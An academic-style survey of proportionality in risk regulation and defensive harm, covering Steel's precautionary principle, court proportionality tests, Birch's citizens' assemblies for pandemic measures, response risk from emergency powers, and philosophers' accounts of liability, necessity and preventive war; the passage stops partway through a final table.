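One reply is that few people defend so strong a principle. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. But Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that requiring a minimum of evidence doesn't remove the contradiction. If the evidence that a precaution is harmful also meets that minimum, the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and avoiding it.

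Steel also rejects the suggestion that people should consider only the danger they set out to prevent. Giving antibiotics to surgical patients is a precaution against infection, but doctors deciding on a general practice can't ignore the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. It also doesn't help to say that the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Because regulating is something a government does, this would be a reason against regulation.

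### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel thinks the concept of proportionality can solve the problem if someone makes it precise. On his account, each version of the precautionary principle specifies how bad a possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what people should then do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book, describes the two requirements that make up proportionality:

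- **Consistency:** a version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** a version must recommend less costly precautions over more costly ones.

Suppose the precautionary principle applies to anything that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. Steel counts climate change as a possible catastrophe because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would lower global economic output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider catastrophic. So the principle recommends the tax without also recommending against it.

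Nuclear power is a harder case. A reactor accident might be a catastrophe, but so might the warming caused by the coal that would replace the reactors. A ban would then fail the consistency requirement. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* asks whether keeping nuclear power might now be the truly precautionary choice. Since Steel allows different versions of the principle in different contexts, he could require stronger evidence of catastrophe. If the evidence about warming met the new standard and the evidence about reactors did not, the principle would recommend restricting coal and no longer recommend banning reactors.

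This answers the charge of contradiction, but the test's result now depends heavily on what counts as a "catastrophe". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article objects that Steel doesn't explain what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic one, or how to compare the two. Someone who counted a 3.5% fall in output as a catastrophe would conclude that the carbon tax fails Steel's test.

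Steel's two requirements can also permit a precaution that causes more expected harm than it averts, if the harm it causes falls short of a catastrophe. Suppose the principle applies to possible harms of a million deaths or more. An industry has a 1% chance of killing 2 million people, and closing it would certainly kill 100,000. Closure passes the consistency requirement because 100,000 deaths are too few to trigger the principle, and it passes the efficiency requirement if no less harmful precaution would work. But it averts only 20,000 expected deaths, a fifth of the number it causes. Steel could avoid this result by requiring stronger evidence that the industry is dangerous, but his two requirements don't include a direct comparison of the harm done with the harm averted.

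In later work with Paul Bartha, Steel represented the principle with "lexical" utilities, which give avoiding catastrophe priority over everything else. If both options could lead to catastrophe, people choose the one that is less likely to, and other losses matter only when the chances are equal. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, criticises this model but grants that it satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Without continuity, even the smallest increase in the chance of catastrophe can outweigh any ordinary loss.

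### The test that courts use

Courts have a more detailed test of proportionality, which they use when a public measure restricts a fundamental right. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, describes four stages:

1. **Legitimate aim:** the measure must have a proper purpose. Canadian courts also require the purpose to be important enough to justify overriding a right.
2. **Suitability:** the measure must be capable of achieving that purpose.
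3. **Necessity:** no equally effective measure would restrict the right less.
4. **Balancing:** the benefits must be proportionate to the harm done to the right.

German tobacco companies, for example, challenged a rule that made them print health warnings on their products. The German Constitutional Court found the warnings suitable and necessary for protecting smokers' health, and then judged the burden on the companies reasonable (Afonso da Silva, 2023, *Balancing may be everywhere, but the proportionality test is not*).

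Bilchitz thinks a strict reading of the necessity stage could have led to the opposite result. The government might have made the companies pay for a public education campaign, which could have worked better without changing their packets. Judges can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure, so very few laws would survive a strict reading. But requiring the alternative to be *equally* effective can also make the stage too weak. If a campaign would persuade slightly fewer smokers to stop, it doesn't count as an alternative, however much milder it is.

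Bilchitz concludes that judges already have to do some weighing at the necessity stage, where they must decide, often with little evidence, how much effectiveness to give up for a milder measure. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy's rule for the balancing stage is that the greater the harm to one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. This rule gives judges some direction, but it doesn't specify how many lives a measure must save to justify a given harm to a right.

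Afonso da Silva adds that the test is a tool for reviewing what the state has already done. Judges use it to decide whether a measure may stand, not to find the best one, so two very different precautions could both pass.

In 2000, the European Commission issued a communication on the precautionary principle to guide officials choosing precautions in the European Union. According to Sunstein, it calls for a scientific evaluation of the possible harm before anyone invokes the principle. Under this guidance, precautions should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, nondiscriminatory and consistent with similar measures taken before. Officials should also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible.

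Sunstein finds most of this sensible. He objects only to the statement that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. A very slight improvement in health wouldn't justify an enormous expense, and large expenses can also damage health. However, the guidance lets decision-makers choose the level of protection. If they choose a very high level, a very burdensome precaution can be proportional to it.

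### Birch's objections to cost-benefit analysis

Birch (2024), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, offers a test of proportionality for choosing between precautions. His general rule is to take proportionate precautions against any urgent and credible threat of grave harm. He gives three reasons for not using cost-benefit analysis to determine which precautions are proportionate.

First, the probabilities are often too uncertain. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government's scientific advisers modelled a "reasonable worst-case scenario" without saying how likely it was, because they didn't think the data supported a figure. They could have reported their personal degrees of belief, but when there is little evidence, these mostly reflect people's prior opinions. Birch sees no good reason for scientists' prior opinions to settle major questions of policy.

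Birch also objects that cost-benefit analysis normally treats everyone as risk-neutral. Even if 12 weeks of isolation and a certain chance of catching the virus had the same expected utility for everyone, some people would strongly prefer the isolation and others would strongly prefer to take the chance. Birch finds both attitudes reasonable. Analysts could include attitudes to risk, as Buchak's theory does, but they would still have to decide whose attitudes count and how much. Birch thinks a democratic society should make that decision democratically.

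Finally, Birch doubts that there is a common unit for all the harms involved. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the person's health. He doesn't think it can measure what children lose when schools close, or the possible injustice of making them sacrifice so much for older generations.

These are strong reasons not to let an analyst's total settle the matter, but the comparisons are still necessary. Whoever decides about schools has to judge whether the protection is worth the lost education. Birch accepts that a cost-benefit analysis can inform the discussion, provided people can examine its value judgements.

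### Birch's four tests

Birch would have a citizens' assembly apply four tests, in this order.

**Permissibility in principle.** The assembly rules out any measure that would be unacceptable in all circumstances. Legal experts exclude measures that violate absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, but governments may restrict many other rights for a good enough reason, as they did during lockdowns. The assembly may also exclude a lawful measure, for example if it decides that compulsory vaccination departs too far from the society's shared values.

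**Adequacy.** The response must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible option can do that, the response must reduce the risk as much as any permissible option can. Experts estimate how much each option would reduce the risk, but citizens decide what level is acceptable.

Reasonable necessity requires that a response impose no more harm or cost than is reasonably needed to address the threat adequately. In 2018 the European Union banned three neonicotinoid pesticides because they were credibly linked to the collapse of bee colonies. Officials thought that banning all synthetic pesticides would be excessive for that threat.

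**Consistency** requires that the assembly be able to justify any break with past practice, though it need not follow precedent. The measures must also be consistent with one another. The British government's were not in summer 2020, when it encouraged people to eat in restaurants while preparing for a second wave of infections. Like Steel, Birch also requires that the response not create a new threat serious enough to justify reversing the response.

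The assembly's members would come from a standing pool of about 6,000 randomly selected citizens who resemble the wider population. When a threat appeared, 150 to 300 of them would meet online, question experts and vote on whether it was urgent, credible and grave. If they decided it was, they or a second assembly would apply the four tests to a shortlist of responses. Ideally they would spend a day on each test, though in an emergency they might have to do everything in one day. They could then meet weekly to review what the government was doing.

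Birch acknowledges worries about speed, competence and accountability, including who would answer for a disastrous decision. He replies that the members need only a basic grasp of risk, and that people without specialist knowledge may be better at judging whether a burden can be justified to the public.

### Borders and schools in the pandemic

Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan closed their borders to foreigners on 19 or 20 March 2020 and made returning citizens quarantine in hotels. A month earlier, British advisers had called complete closure "draconian". Birch uses his tests to identify what people should have asked:

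- Closure is permissible in principle, because neither the right to travel nor the right to return home is absolute in international law.
- It might only have postponed the epidemic. But countries could use the delay to expand hospitals and testing, so Birch finds it plausible that a package including closure would do at least as well as any other.
- Necessity is less clear. Closures seem to have kept the virus out early on, but may have achieved little once it was spreading inside a country. Australia also limited the number of arrivals to what its quarantine hotels could hold. Letting some people isolate at home might have been enough, depending on how far the public could trust them to do it.
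- Closure can cause food shortages in countries that import much of their food, which could make it inconsistent.

British schools closed on 20 March 2020 for about three months. Government modellers estimated that this would lower the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 10% to 20%. The epidemic shrinks when that number is below 1. The modellers couldn't say how likely school closures were to bring it below 1, but they were nearly certain that closures would not make the epidemic worse. They could therefore compare closing schools with keeping them open without knowing how likely either was to succeed, and this kind of judgement can be used in the adequacy test.

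In January 2021 British schools were closed again, and the advisers put the reproduction number between 0.7 and 1.1. They thought reopening schools would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5, which gives a range from 0.77 to 1.65. With the schools open, the epidemic might have kept shrinking or grown quickly.

The epidemiologist Sarah Lewis and her colleagues argued that the truly precautionary choice was to keep schools open, because closure exposed children to isolation, abuse, poorer mental health and lower future earnings. Birch treats this as a serious objection under the consistency test. He thinks it would have been very strong against an early proposal from Imperial College London to close schools for two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. A government could partly make up for one or two closures with extra teaching, but not for abuse that happened during them.

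Birch finds it plausible that an assembly would have accepted the closures of 2020 and early 2021 but not an indefinite series of them. No country held such an assembly, so this is a guess. His tests don't settle the cases, and he doesn't intend them to, because he is proposing a procedure rather than a decision rule.

### When an acceptable risk is not the best one

Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people, so its expected harm is 1,000 deaths. The government can choose between two responses, X and Y.

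| | Remaining chance | Expected deaths averted | Cost, in equivalent deaths | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 900 | 50 | 850 |
| Y | 0.5% | 950 | 95 | 855 |

The expected-harm view favours Y, because moving from X to Y averts another 50 expected deaths at an extra cost equal to 45. But if the assembly decides that a 1% risk is acceptable, Birch's tests favour X, because X is adequate and Y imposes more cost than necessary.

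The courts' version of necessity would not exclude Y, because that test rules out a measure only when an alternative is equally effective, and X is less effective. The judges would have to decide about Y at the balancing stage. In Birch's procedure, most of that balancing happens when the assembly chooses the acceptable level.

The assembly might accept 1% because going further costs too much. It has then weighed the extra cost against the extra safety, as the expected-harm view requires, but reached a different answer. Or it might choose 1% without considering the cost, perhaps because people accept similar risks elsewhere. That can lead to strange results. If Y cost only 51, the assembly would still choose X, giving up 50 expected lives to avoid an extra cost equal to one life.

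Birch rejects a single threshold for all cases, so an assembly could lower the acceptable level of risk when it saw how small a burden Y imposed. This would be sensible, but it would also mean comparing burdens with benefits. The tests therefore work best if the assembly considers the burden of further safety when it decides what is acceptable. They do seem to involve weighing harms, though not always *expected* harms, because members can give extra weight to the worst outcomes or to burdens that fall on children.

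The problem is more serious when no option reduces the risk to the acceptable level. Suppose the assembly will accept only a 0.1% risk, and a third response, Z, would cut the risk to 0.4% but impose burdens equivalent to 2,000 deaths. No other permissible option reduces the risk as much, so only Z is adequate. But Z averts only 960 expected deaths, so its burdens are more than twice as great as the harm it prevents. The assembly could still reject Z under the consistency test if those burdens amounted to a serious new threat. Otherwise, it would have to reconsider what it meant by "reasonably" necessary.

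The case for Y also depends on unusually exact figures. If Y left a 0.6% risk, its net benefit would fall to 845 and X would be better. Experts can seldom estimate the probability of a rare disaster that precisely. When they can't, it is reasonable to choose the cheapest response that is clearly good enough, and the expected-harm view gives no firm reason not to.

However, vague language can hide a real difference. Birch wants experts to use a standard scale of verbal probabilities, and on the British government scale he discusses as an example, even a 5% chance counts as "remote". X and Y would both leave a "remote chance" of disaster, so an assembly that heard only those words wouldn't know that Y halves the remaining risk.

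Birch says that the people who will be taking the risks should decide which are acceptable. But the response may burden different people. When schools closed, children bore much of the burden and older people received much of the protection. A representative assembly includes members of many groups, but a majority can still vote for safety measures that burden a minority. Birch's tests require the assembly to justify the burden to those affected, which a simple vote on the acceptable level of risk would not.

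### Dangers created by the response

A response can also do harm that nobody intends. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this danger "response risk" and argue that research on existential risk neglects it. One of their examples is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or another disaster stopped the spraying, temperatures could rise very quickly.

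Cremer and Kemp are especially worried about emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still support a large surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp expect fear of extinction to make even more extreme measures seem justified. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for each disaster's severity. The correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since countries that grant such powers may differ in other ways.

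The expected-harm view already requires people to count such dangers among a response's harms. Suppose Y would give officials new powers, with a 1% chance of abuses that kill 1,000 people. That adds 10 expected deaths and lowers Y's net benefit to 845, so X becomes the better choice. Even a 0.5% chance would remove Y's advantage.

This correction works less well when the stakes are astronomical. If a threat endangers 10¹⁵ future lives, a response that lowers its probability by one in a million saves a billion expected lives. The expected-harm view would justify that response even if it were certain to kill 500 million people. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects. They want deliberative assemblies to review proposals for reducing existential risk.

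Cremer and Kemp's main target is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom suggests that the world might need constant surveillance of everyone, with police ready to intervene, and perhaps a world government. Cremer and Kemp reply that would-be autocrats could use such proposals to undermine democracy, and that a permanent surveillance state could itself be a catastrophe. In their account, Bostrom anticipates abuse, since he imagines AI monitoring the officials who run the surveillance. He also considers the obvious alternative, halting dangerous technologies, "hardly realistic" and so damaging that it would amount to a catastrophe.

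Toby Ord also warns against giving up technological progress, because without it humanity would eventually fall victim to natural dangers. This is a weak argument against a temporary halt. Cremer and Kemp cite estimates that put the natural risk of extinction at no more than about 0.05% per century, and at that rate it would take nearly 140,000 years to reach an even chance of extinction. They add that people could develop defences against asteroids without developing every dangerous technology. They point to the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war as evidence that governments can hold a technology back, since the treaty seems to have curtailed research on weather modification.

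Defenders of existential-risk research can better answer the charge that it could justify almost anything by limiting the sacrifices governments may impose, as Ord did in his exchange with Shulman and Thornley, or by recommending only what a conventional cost-benefit analysis supports, as Shulman and Thornley do. Either limit would rule out the response that kills 500 million people, but some dangerous grants of emergency powers would still pass, because their harm is much harder to foresee.

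Democratic approval is an imperfect safeguard too. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and frightened voters may welcome powers they later regret. Cremer and Kemp also acknowledge a common complaint that the public is too cautious about nuclear power, and such caution can mean burning more coal. An assembly with time to hear about the dangers of both the threat and the response would probably do better than a legislature voting 45 days after an attack, but Birch's emergency assemblies might have only a day.

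## Harming people to avert a threat

Suppose an air strike on a military target would stop an army from killing 20 civilians but would kill 10 people. On the expected-harm view, the strike is justified because it averts twice as many deaths as it causes. Most people would first want to know who the 10 are. If they are the soldiers about to kill the civilians, few people apart from pacifists would object. If they are other civilians who live beside the target, the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, judges the strike disproportionate, even though it would save more civilians than it killed.

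### Lost rights and overridden rights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common ways to justify harming people against their will, with a case for each:

- **Murder:** Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy, and Victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him.
- **Trolley:** a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman.

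Attacker is *liable* to be killed by the grenade. Because of his part in the threat, he lacks his usual right not to be killed. He therefore has no complaint, nobody owes him compensation, and he may not fight back. The workman keeps his right, so anyone who diverts the trolley needs a *lesser-evil justification*, which means that enough is at stake to override that right. The name is a little misleading, because the good must be substantially greater than the harm, not just slightly greater. Many people think that someone harmed in this way is owed compensation.

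The expected-harm view has trouble with the simpler of these cases. Killing Attacker causes one death and averts one, so it averts no more harm than it causes. If his attack had only a 90% chance of succeeding, killing him would cause more expected harm than it averted. A defender of the view could also count the people Attacker might kill later, or the murders his death might deter. But Victim may surely defend himself even if Attacker would never hurt anyone else and nobody would hear about the killing.

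Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Some require blame, some require only moral responsibility, and Judith Jarvis Thomson held that being about to kill someone without a right to do so is enough. The hardest cases involve small risks. A careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through no fault of her own, and a pedestrian can survive only by blowing up the car with her inside. McMahan thinks she is liable, because she chose to drive and knew that driving carries a small risk of killing someone. But if a terrorist has secretly rigged a man's phone to set off a bomb, McMahan thinks the man is not liable when he makes a call, because he had no reason to suspect danger.

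The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the difference between the phone and car cases looks like one of degree, since a rigged phone is possible, but much less likely than a car accident. A tiny difference in probability would then determine whether someone loses the right to life. David Rodin's *Justifying Harm* (2011) avoids this result by separating the risk from the harm. Rodin argues that pedestrians have no right against the small risk that careful driving imposes, and that if the brakes fail, the driver is in effect a passenger.

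### Narrow and wide proportionality

A person who is liable to some harm is not thereby liable to every harm. In the encyclopedia's case Slap, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower. Although Angela is in the wrong, Victoria must put up with the slap rather than use the flamethrower.

In another case, Grenade, Andy attacks Victor, who can defend himself only with a grenade that will also harm Billy, an innocent bystander. McMahan would have Victor pass two tests:

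- **Narrow proportionality** concerns Andy. The harm to him must not exceed the amount to which he is liable.
- **Wide proportionality** concerns Billy. The good that Victor achieves must be great enough to override Billy's right.

The limit on harming Andy is much looser than the limit on harming Billy. Andy may be liable to more harm than he threatens. McMahan thinks, for example, that a defender may kill a torturer if nothing else will stop the torture, although death would be the greater harm. Harm to Billy has to be much smaller than the harm it prevents. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan argues that killing a bystander as a side effect of saving one person fails the wide test, because death would not be substantially less bad for the bystander than for the person saved.

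Both tests can also apply to the same person. Suppose someone only partly responsible for an attack is liable to a broken arm, but stopping him requires breaking both his legs as well. There is a liability justification for breaking his arm, but breaking his legs needs a lesser-evil justification, which there may be if he would otherwise kill ten people. McMahan calls this a combined justification.

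### A thousand attackers

The two tests differ most in how they treat the number of people killed. In *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*, McMahan imagines a thousand murderers who come for the same innocent woman one after another, so that she will die unless she kills them all. He suspects most people would allow her to do so. But if she could stop a single murderer only by also killing five bystanders, she would have to let him kill her.

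| Defence | People killed | People saved | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one murderer | 1 | 1 | Permissible |
| Kill a thousand murderers | 1,000 | 1 | Permissible, most people would probably say |
| Kill one murderer and five bystanders | 6 | 1 | Wrong |
| Bomb a military target, killing 10 civilians | 10 | 20 | Wrong, in McMahan's view |

Only the last of these defences averts more deaths than it causes, and McMahan rejects it.

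The usual explanation of why the woman may kill all thousand murderers is that liability works by pairwise comparison. Her life is compared with each murderer's separately, and in each comparison the murderer is the one who should bear the harm. This procedure never adds the murderers' deaths together, so it sets no limit on how many she may kill.

McMahan finds that hard to accept when the attackers are not to blame. If a thousand careful drivers were all about to hit the same pedestrian through freakish bad luck, he doubts that the pedestrian would be permitted to kill them all. Rodin answers that each driver may be liable, but their deaths together are still too great an evil. On this view, harms to liable people are added up but count for much less. If a liable person's death counts for a hundredth of an innocent person's, a thousand such deaths count as ten, which outweighs one life.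 Patrick Tomlin's *Violence in Proportion* (2025), the first philosophical monograph on the subject, also discusses how to add harms together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him with Rodin among those who think the badness of so much killing can outweigh liability.

Even a person whose own contribution makes no difference can be liable. In the encyclopedia's Bathtub case, a villain holds his victim down while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown him. The victim would still drown if any one helper were absent. Yet it seems plausible that the victim may kill one of them if he must do so to escape. McMahan is less sure about a similar case in which a thousand people each press a button that adds a barely perceptible pain, and together torture someone for hours. Some philosophers he has asked would allow the victim to kill all thousand.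 He tentatively would not, because each death would spare the victim almost no pain.

### Means and side effects

How a bystander dies also matters to most writers on self-defence. A bomb may kill people near a target whom the bomber would gladly have spared, or the bomber may kill them on purpose, to frighten their government into surrender. McMahan thinks that killing people as a means can be justified, but that it takes far more to justify it. He illustrates this with figures that he admits are artificially precise:

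- Killing five innocent people as a side effect is proportionate if it saves 100.
- Killing six as a side effect of saving 100 is disproportionate.
- Killing five as a means of saving 100 is clearly disproportionate, and killing five as a means of saving 300 may be too.
- Killing five as a means of saving 10,000 is permissible.

If the weights are constant, these figures imply that a death caused as a side effect counts as much as between 17 and 20 deaths averted, and a death caused as a means as much as between 20 and 2,000. The trolley case suggests a lower figure for side effects, since many people would divert the trolley to save only five. The expected-harm formula could include such weights, but they would come from a theory of rights. They would no longer measure how bad a death is for the person who dies, and the same death would count differently depending on who caused it and how.

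In another of McMahan's cases, a strike would again save 20 civilians, but it would kill no civilians directly. It would kill 10 enemy soldiers who also work as medics, each of whom was going to save a civilian's life by surgery the next day. Ten soldiers and ten civilians would therefore die, so the strike would save no lives on balance. McMahan still thinks it proportionate, because the constraint against preventing people from being saved is weaker than the constraint against killing them. He rejected the strike that would kill 10 civilians directly, even though it would save more lives on balance.

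### When the attack might not come

In the cases so far, the defender has known what would happen. Real defenders seldom do, and the natural adjustment is to compare the expected harm of the defence with the expected harm it averts. This works well enough for property. In an example of Rodin's, your faulty watering system is certain to do $100 of damage to my carpet, and I may do $100 of damage to the system to stop it. If there were only a 10% chance that it would damage the carpet, I could justify doing less damage to the system.

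Then he supposes that someone is about to play Russian roulette on another person, using a gun with one bullet in its ten chambers. It seems permissible to kill the gunman, although this causes one death and averts only a tenth of a death on average. Rodin's explanation is that money can make up for a ruined carpet, but nothing can make up for a lost life. He thinks liability varies with the probability of harm when the loss can be compensated, but that a minimum level of risk may be enough when a life is at stake.

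Tomlin treats proportionality under uncertainty as a separate puzzle, and he considers the simple comparison of expected harm with expected good flawed. A slight change to the roulette case illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a stranger is reaching into his coat, and there is a 10% chance that he will draw a gun and kill you and a 90% chance that he will take out his phone. The expected harm is a tenth of a death, the same as in the roulette case. But the roulette player has knowingly put someone's life at risk, whichever chamber comes up, while if you shoot the stranger, you will probably have killed a man who was doing nothing wrong.

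The average of the possible harms can also match a threat that nobody poses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a man is about to kill you and a 95% chance that he is about to slap you. The average harm is something like a severe beating. Quite serious force may be proportionate to that, but he is not going to beat you. Serious force would be too much if he is about to slap you, though anything less might not be enough if he is about to kill you.

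It is possible to keep the arithmetic and repair it, by deciding how much each death counts in each outcome before taking the average. Suppose that a murderer's death counts for nothing and an innocent stranger's counts for 20 deaths averted. If *p* is the probability that the man in the coat will kill *N* people, shooting him is justified when

$$pN > 20(1-p)$$

You need to be more than 95% sure if he would kill one person, but only about 17% sure if he would kill 100. No single level of confidence is right for both cases, which is one reason to doubt rules such as "never kill unless you are 90% sure". The philosopher Seth Lazar rejects such thresholds in *In Dubious Battle* and prefers to fit the ethics of killing into a broader decision theory.

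### Vallentyne's distant attacker

Expected harm is more central in Peter Vallentyne's *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing* and the paper that follows it. He holds that people may use force against someone who poses an unjust threat if the force lowers the expected harm to them, does no more harm than necessary, and is proportionate. In his view, even a 1% chance of an attack ten years from now can justify some defensive force, and it can justify killing if the attack would be harmful enough.

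Vallentyne's proportionality rule sets an exact limit on how much a defender may harm a target. If the target is not responsible for the harm he would do, his interests count as much as the defender's, so the defence may harm him no more than would some option that minimises the combined harm to both. If he is responsible, that option's combined harm may exceed the minimum by up to the amount of harm for which he is responsible. Vallentyne sets out the rule only for self-defence against attackers who aren't culpable, but he hopes to extend it to the defence of others.

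Suppose that extension works, and that only death will stop a man who has a 1% chance of killing *N* people. If he is not responsible for the danger, killing him is proportionate once *N* reaches 100, because the expected harm is then one death. If he is fully responsible, 50 is enough, because the expected harm is half a death and his responsibility adds another half, which brings the limit to one death. Vallentyne believes the limits are far weaker still against culpable attackers.

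Many people will find this alarming. If there were 100 such men, each with a 1% chance of killing 150 people, the rule would allow defenders to kill all of them, even though about 99 would never have hurt anyone. Vallentyne can reply that each man did pose a threat, because the probabilities in his rule are objective facts and not the defender's guesses. But he also notes that if determinism is true, every objective probability is zero or one. In that case, 99 of the men posed no threat, and his rule doesn't permit killing them. The defenders can't tell which man is dangerous, so the rule gives them no usable advice.

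Vallentyne thinks defenders know so little that it may be wise in practice to act only against attacks that are imminent, very likely or already happening. He also accepts a near-absolute prohibition on harming innocent bystanders, and therefore doubts that targeted killing by states is permissible in practice. So even he does not hold the expected-harm view of responses. He uses expected harm to determine what a defender may do to the person who poses the threat, but mostly not to determine what the defender may do to bystanders.

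### Necessity

A proportionate defence can still be wrong if a gentler one would have worked. McMahan explains that a proportionality test compares a defence with doing nothing, while a necessity test compares it with other ways of stopping the same threat. Failing the proportionality test is usually worse for the victim, because someone whose only effective defence is disproportionate has to submit, whereas an unnecessary defence can be replaced with another.

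Alternatives are rarely equally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which killing an attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim's life. Killing him probably counts as necessary if breaking his arm has only a 0.1 chance of saving the victim, but perhaps not if breaking his arm has a 0.7 chance.

These judgements show roughly how much the attacker's life counts. Killing him adds 0.8 to the victim's chance of survival in the first version and 0.2 in the second. Leaving the broken arm aside, someone who would kill in the first version but not in the second must value the attacker's life at between 0.2 and 0.8 of the victim's. But even at 0.2, killing more than five attackers to save one person would do more harm than good, and killing a thousand would be far out of proportion. Anyone who accepts both sets of verdicts therefore can't use one fixed discount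 for attackers. Jonathan Quong and Joanna Firth might help explain this. They think even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others can avoid it with little sacrifice. The attacker's complaint would then be strong if the victim could easily have avoided harming him, and weak otherwise.

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Lazar tries several rules for choosing between defences and finds that those with a cut-off fail. One such rule permits the least harmful of the proportionate defences that are most likely to succeed. If shooting an attacker dead has a 0.9 chance of working, and disarming her, which would break a rib, has a 0.85 chance, the rule permits killing her to raise the chance of success by 0.05. Lazar concludes that defenders have to weigh the extra harm of each option against the extra protection it gives. Suppose one defence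 inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units of harm than the first but averts only four more.

This is close to the rule of choosing the response with the least expected harm. The main difference is that Lazar weights the harms before comparing them, so harm to a bystander counts for more than harm to an attacker. He also judges necessity by the evidence a reasonable defender would have. A man who shoots his attacker does not fail the test just because a button under his desk that he didn't know about would have raised a barrier between them.

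It is less clear how widely a defender has to look for alternatives. Suppose you have time to save only one of two people. You can save Alice by killing her attacker, or save Vicky by making a loud noise that scares her attacker away. Killing is necessary to save Alice but not to save a life, so some philosophers conclude that you should save Vicky. McMahan raises the same issue for states. A government might be able to pay either for a war that saves 10,000 people from massacre or for a programme that saves 100,000 from disease. He thinks the war could be necessary and proportionate and still be wrong, because it would use up the money for the programme.

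### Whether a risky killing is less wrong than a certain one

Responses to large threats often kill bystanders by accident, as when a new vaccine has a rare fatal side effect. Nobody knew beforehand that those people would die, which might make their deaths easier to justify than deaths that were certain. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that the probability of killing someone affects how gravely that person is wronged, even if they die.

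In Lazar's example, Allie demolishes a building for profit and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the building has been checked, and she thinks there is a 0.01 chance that anyone is inside. In another, she can hear a voice that might be a television, and she thinks the chance is 0.8. Lazar thinks that what she does to Bruce is objectively worse in the second version. Many philosophers would say that she is more to blame in that version, but that what she does to Bruce is equally bad in both, judged by all the facts.

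One of Lazar's arguments is about respect. When Allie goes ahead at a probability of 0.8, she treats avoiding an innocent death as worth no more than 1.25 times her profit. At 0.01, she might think it worth up to 100 times as much. His other argument is about security. People have an interest in not depending on luck for their survival, and Allie makes Bruce depend on it much more when she is willing to proceed at 0.8. A critic could accept both criticisms of Allie but deny that they make the killing itself worse. Lazar answers with a gun that has 1,000 chambers. If she fires it at Bruce and he survives, she has surely wronged him more by loading 999 bullets than by loading one, and Lazar sees no reason why that complaint should disappear if the shot kills him.

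The same reasoning applies when the doubt is about whether the victim is innocent. In Lazar's example, Allie kills a man she thinks may be a sniper, but he is actually holding a camera. She wrongs him less if she was 99% sure he was a sniper than if she was 20% sure.

Like a probability cut-off, Lazar's principle gives different results depending on how people divide up a risk. If a company demolishes 100 buildings, each with an independent 1% chance of having someone inside, each demolition is a low-risk act, but the manager who orders all 100 will probably kill someone. Lazar thinks it makes no difference whether the agent knows which person might die, so the manager can't claim that each possible victim faced only a small risk. On his principle, the manager's order is a much graver wrong than any single demolition, although the order and the 100 separate demolitions cause the same deaths.

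### Preventive war

States sometimes attack to stop a threat that is neither certain nor close. A *pre-emptive* attack responds to an assault that is about to begin, and a *preventive* one comes earlier. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, and the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* identifies two exceptions in the Charter's text: authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence. A government that attacks early without the Council's approval therefore has to claim self-defence.

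The case for allowing force against a distant attack is that the date of an attack seems morally irrelevant. Vallentyne sees no difference in principle between someone who is 90% likely to attack in two years and someone who is 90% likely to attack in two minutes. There are usually more ways to stop the later attack, so force against it is less often necessary. But when force is the only way to stop it, he thinks the delay is no reason not to use it.

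Traditional accounts of self-defence require an imminent threat. Rodin has no doubt that imminence can affect liability, but asks whether it matters in itself or only because it affects how responsible someone is for the harm. He considers a man dying of an injury that someone deliberately inflicted on him a year ago. If the man could survive only by killing his attacker and taking his organs, it is not clear that he may do so, though the attacker is fully responsible. Rodin suggests this may be because harming people who are remote from a threat tends to involve using them, which is harder to justify than stopping them. That explanation wouldn't protect an army that a state attacks in order to destroy it, because destroying the army doesn't involve using it.

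The stronger objection is that many people killed in a preventive war have done nothing yet. Suppose a neighbouring state may attack in five years and kill 500,000 people. A strike now would remove the danger but kill 10,000 of the state's soldiers and 5,000 of its civilians. The table shows how likely the future attack must be to justify the strike, depending on whether the soldiers are already liable and on how many deaths the strike must avert for each non-liable person it kills.

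| How the deaths count | Required chance of attack |
|---|---|
| All deaths count equally | 3% |
| Soldiers liable, 5 deaths averted per civilian killed | 5% |
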